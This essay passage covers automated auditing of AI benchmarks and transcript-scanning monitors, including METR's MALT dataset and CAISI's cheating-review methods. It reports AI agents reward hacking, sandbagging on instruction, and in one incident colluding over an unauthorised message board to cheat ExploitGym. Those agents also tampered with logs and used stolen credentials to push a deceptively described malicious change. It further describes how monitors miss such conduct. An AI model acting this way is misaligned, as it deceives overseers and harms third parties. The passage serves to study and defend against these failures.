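A patient reader could have found the CORE-Bench labels in the code, so evaluators might do better to have a language model read the benchmark's own files. Tu, Wang and colleagues built BenchGuard to do this (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026). It gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software settings, and asks it to find contradictions among them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one task's instructions specified one file of heart recordings, while the reference solution used another. Several rounds of human review had missed this, perhaps because neither part looks wrong alone.

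The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 flaws that BenchGuard's audit had found. Tu and colleagues then compared how many of the 12 each model identified from the files alone and with an agent's program, its result and the scoring log added. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 10 to 11, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both went from 7 to 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 7. An agent's program helps because it shows how somebody else might reasonably interpret the instructions. But the list of 12 can't include any flaws that the audit missed.

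The biology benchmark BIXBench provided a more independent check, because experts had already revised its questions and corrected 24 separate problems. Here the researchers added only short summaries of what the agents did. With these summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 problems instead of 11, but Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer. All five models also flagged a problem that the experts' revisions had missed, where a reference solution dropped two samples that the question never mentioned. Auditing 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15.

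Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied Auto Benchmark Audit to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. From the files alone, it flagged major flaws in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. People reviewed 56 of these major findings, all from widely used benchmarks, and fully agreed with 73 per cent. The true rate of major flaws may therefore be lower, though the audit will also have missed some.

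Wang and colleagues reran the audit on eight benchmarks with transcripts and test results. The share of tasks flagged with a major flaw rose by 8.5 percentage points on average. The auditor had flagged only about half of the major flaws it found with transcripts as major when it had the files alone. Transcripts revealed problems that arise during a run, such as an environment that no longer matches its description. The files were better for finding leaked tests and unclear task information, which an agent may never run into.

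People who checked 25 major findings from the transcript audit of SWE-bench Verified fully agreed with 92 per cent of them, so the additional flags were probably not mostly false alarms, though more flags do not necessarily mean more real flaws. Reading transcripts and reading files reveal different things. A team that can do only one should read the files, because it can check them before running any agent.

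### METR's labelled transcripts

To test its own monitors, METR built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks. It includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. METR also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but found no natural cases, so it instructed a model to behave in such ways and collected 1,505 transcripts. Because the model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, a second model removed the mentions.

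The best monitors scored 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging on AUC, the ranking score also used for the X-ray models. They caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the good ones. In the example of 1,000 transcripts with 50 real cases, they would flag about 90 transcripts, nearly half of them real cases.

These results are much better than Mohl and colleagues', but the task was probably easier. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that the natural ones lack variety. METR found the natural cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to help sort transcripts. People then reviewed the results. Any kind of reward hacking that all these methods missed isn't among the labelled cases, so failing to detect it doesn't lower a monitor's score.

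METR presumed that 8,229 transcripts were harmless and did not have people check them. It estimates that about 6 per cent of these labels are wrong. That would be nearly 500 transcripts, compared with about 170 confirmed natural cases of any kind of misbehaviour. METR left the unchecked transcripts out when it scored the monitors.

Access to a model's written reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, because a hack has to appear in the code that the agent writes. But it was essential for detecting sandbagging, because an agent that gets a sum wrong on purpose may leave only a wrong sum, which looks the same as an honest mistake. METR thinks some sandbagging probably can't be detected from transcripts at all.

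### When the reader believes the agent

A scanner may have the right evidence and still accept the agent's account. In August 2026, Greenblatt (2026) summarised an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, into an incident at OpenAI. Over a week in July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on an evaluation called ExploitGym. They worked for days on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that developed from the cheating effort.

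The investigators used language models to analyse the transcripts. METR found that one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated how bad the behaviour was.

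Researchers often try to correct a scanner's mistakes by asking a second model, but in this case that would have made the error worse. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour text from similar models, so two readers may share a bias. An agent's transcript is also harder to judge than the Rodney King videotape because it includes the agent's own commentary. Researchers could use a rubric to instruct the scanner to rely on commands and their results and ignore the agent's description of them, but the scanner would then lose the written reasoning that METR's monitors needed to detect sandbagging.

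A scanner that reads one transcript at a time may miss coordinated behaviour. It may detect one agent posting a harmless-looking message and another agent reading it, without connecting the two. In 2026, Stein and colleagues introduced Meerkat, a search system for failures that are visible only across many transcripts. It groups similar transcripts and has an agent investigate the most promising groups. They reported finding nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench as earlier audits had.

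### Oddities that no rubric names

The main argument for scanners is coverage. Even a mediocre scanner can read all 10,000 transcripts in the example and pick out dozens of real cases, while a person has time to read only a few. Human readers also share the weakness of a narrow rubric, since people tend to find what they are looking for, as the experiments on visual search showed. A rubric is also easy to change. When someone thinks of a new kind of cheating, they can run a new scanner over last year's transcripts, which would be impractical with human readers.

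One objection to automated readers is that somebody has to think of a failure before the reader can look for it. Evaluators have tried to reduce this limitation. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the rubric lists the known ways of cheating on each benchmark and adds a category for any other kind. Three models grade each transcript, and CAISI averages their confidence. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, for instance by giving them the intended solution and having them flag every success that differs from it. This can catch a trick that nobody has described, but only if the cheating leads to success. It would miss cases where a model gave up or a customer received the wrong refund.

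Language models sometimes report things that nobody would have put in a rubric. Docent revealed that GPT-4o, after failing an InterCode task repeatedly, had begun to write nonsense about "chestnut facts". But the models that plotted the gorilla data did not mention its strange shape. These two anecdotes don't show how often models notice such oddities. A proper test would plant oddities of many kinds in ordinary transcripts, give the model only a general instruction to summarise or review them, and count how many it mentioned. Mohl and colleagues' sensitivity figures don't measure this, because their scanners were told which flaw to look for.

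No rubric can make up for evidence missing from the transcript. While developing their scanners, Mohl and colleagues planted the correct solutions where agents could find them. Many agents did the task honestly anyway, and some failed as a result. Their transcripts gave little sign that the solutions had been available. A scanner that reported no cheating in those transcripts would have been correct, but another agent could still have found the solutions and cheated. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest running agents that deliberately try to cheat, so that loopholes are more likely to appear in transcripts.
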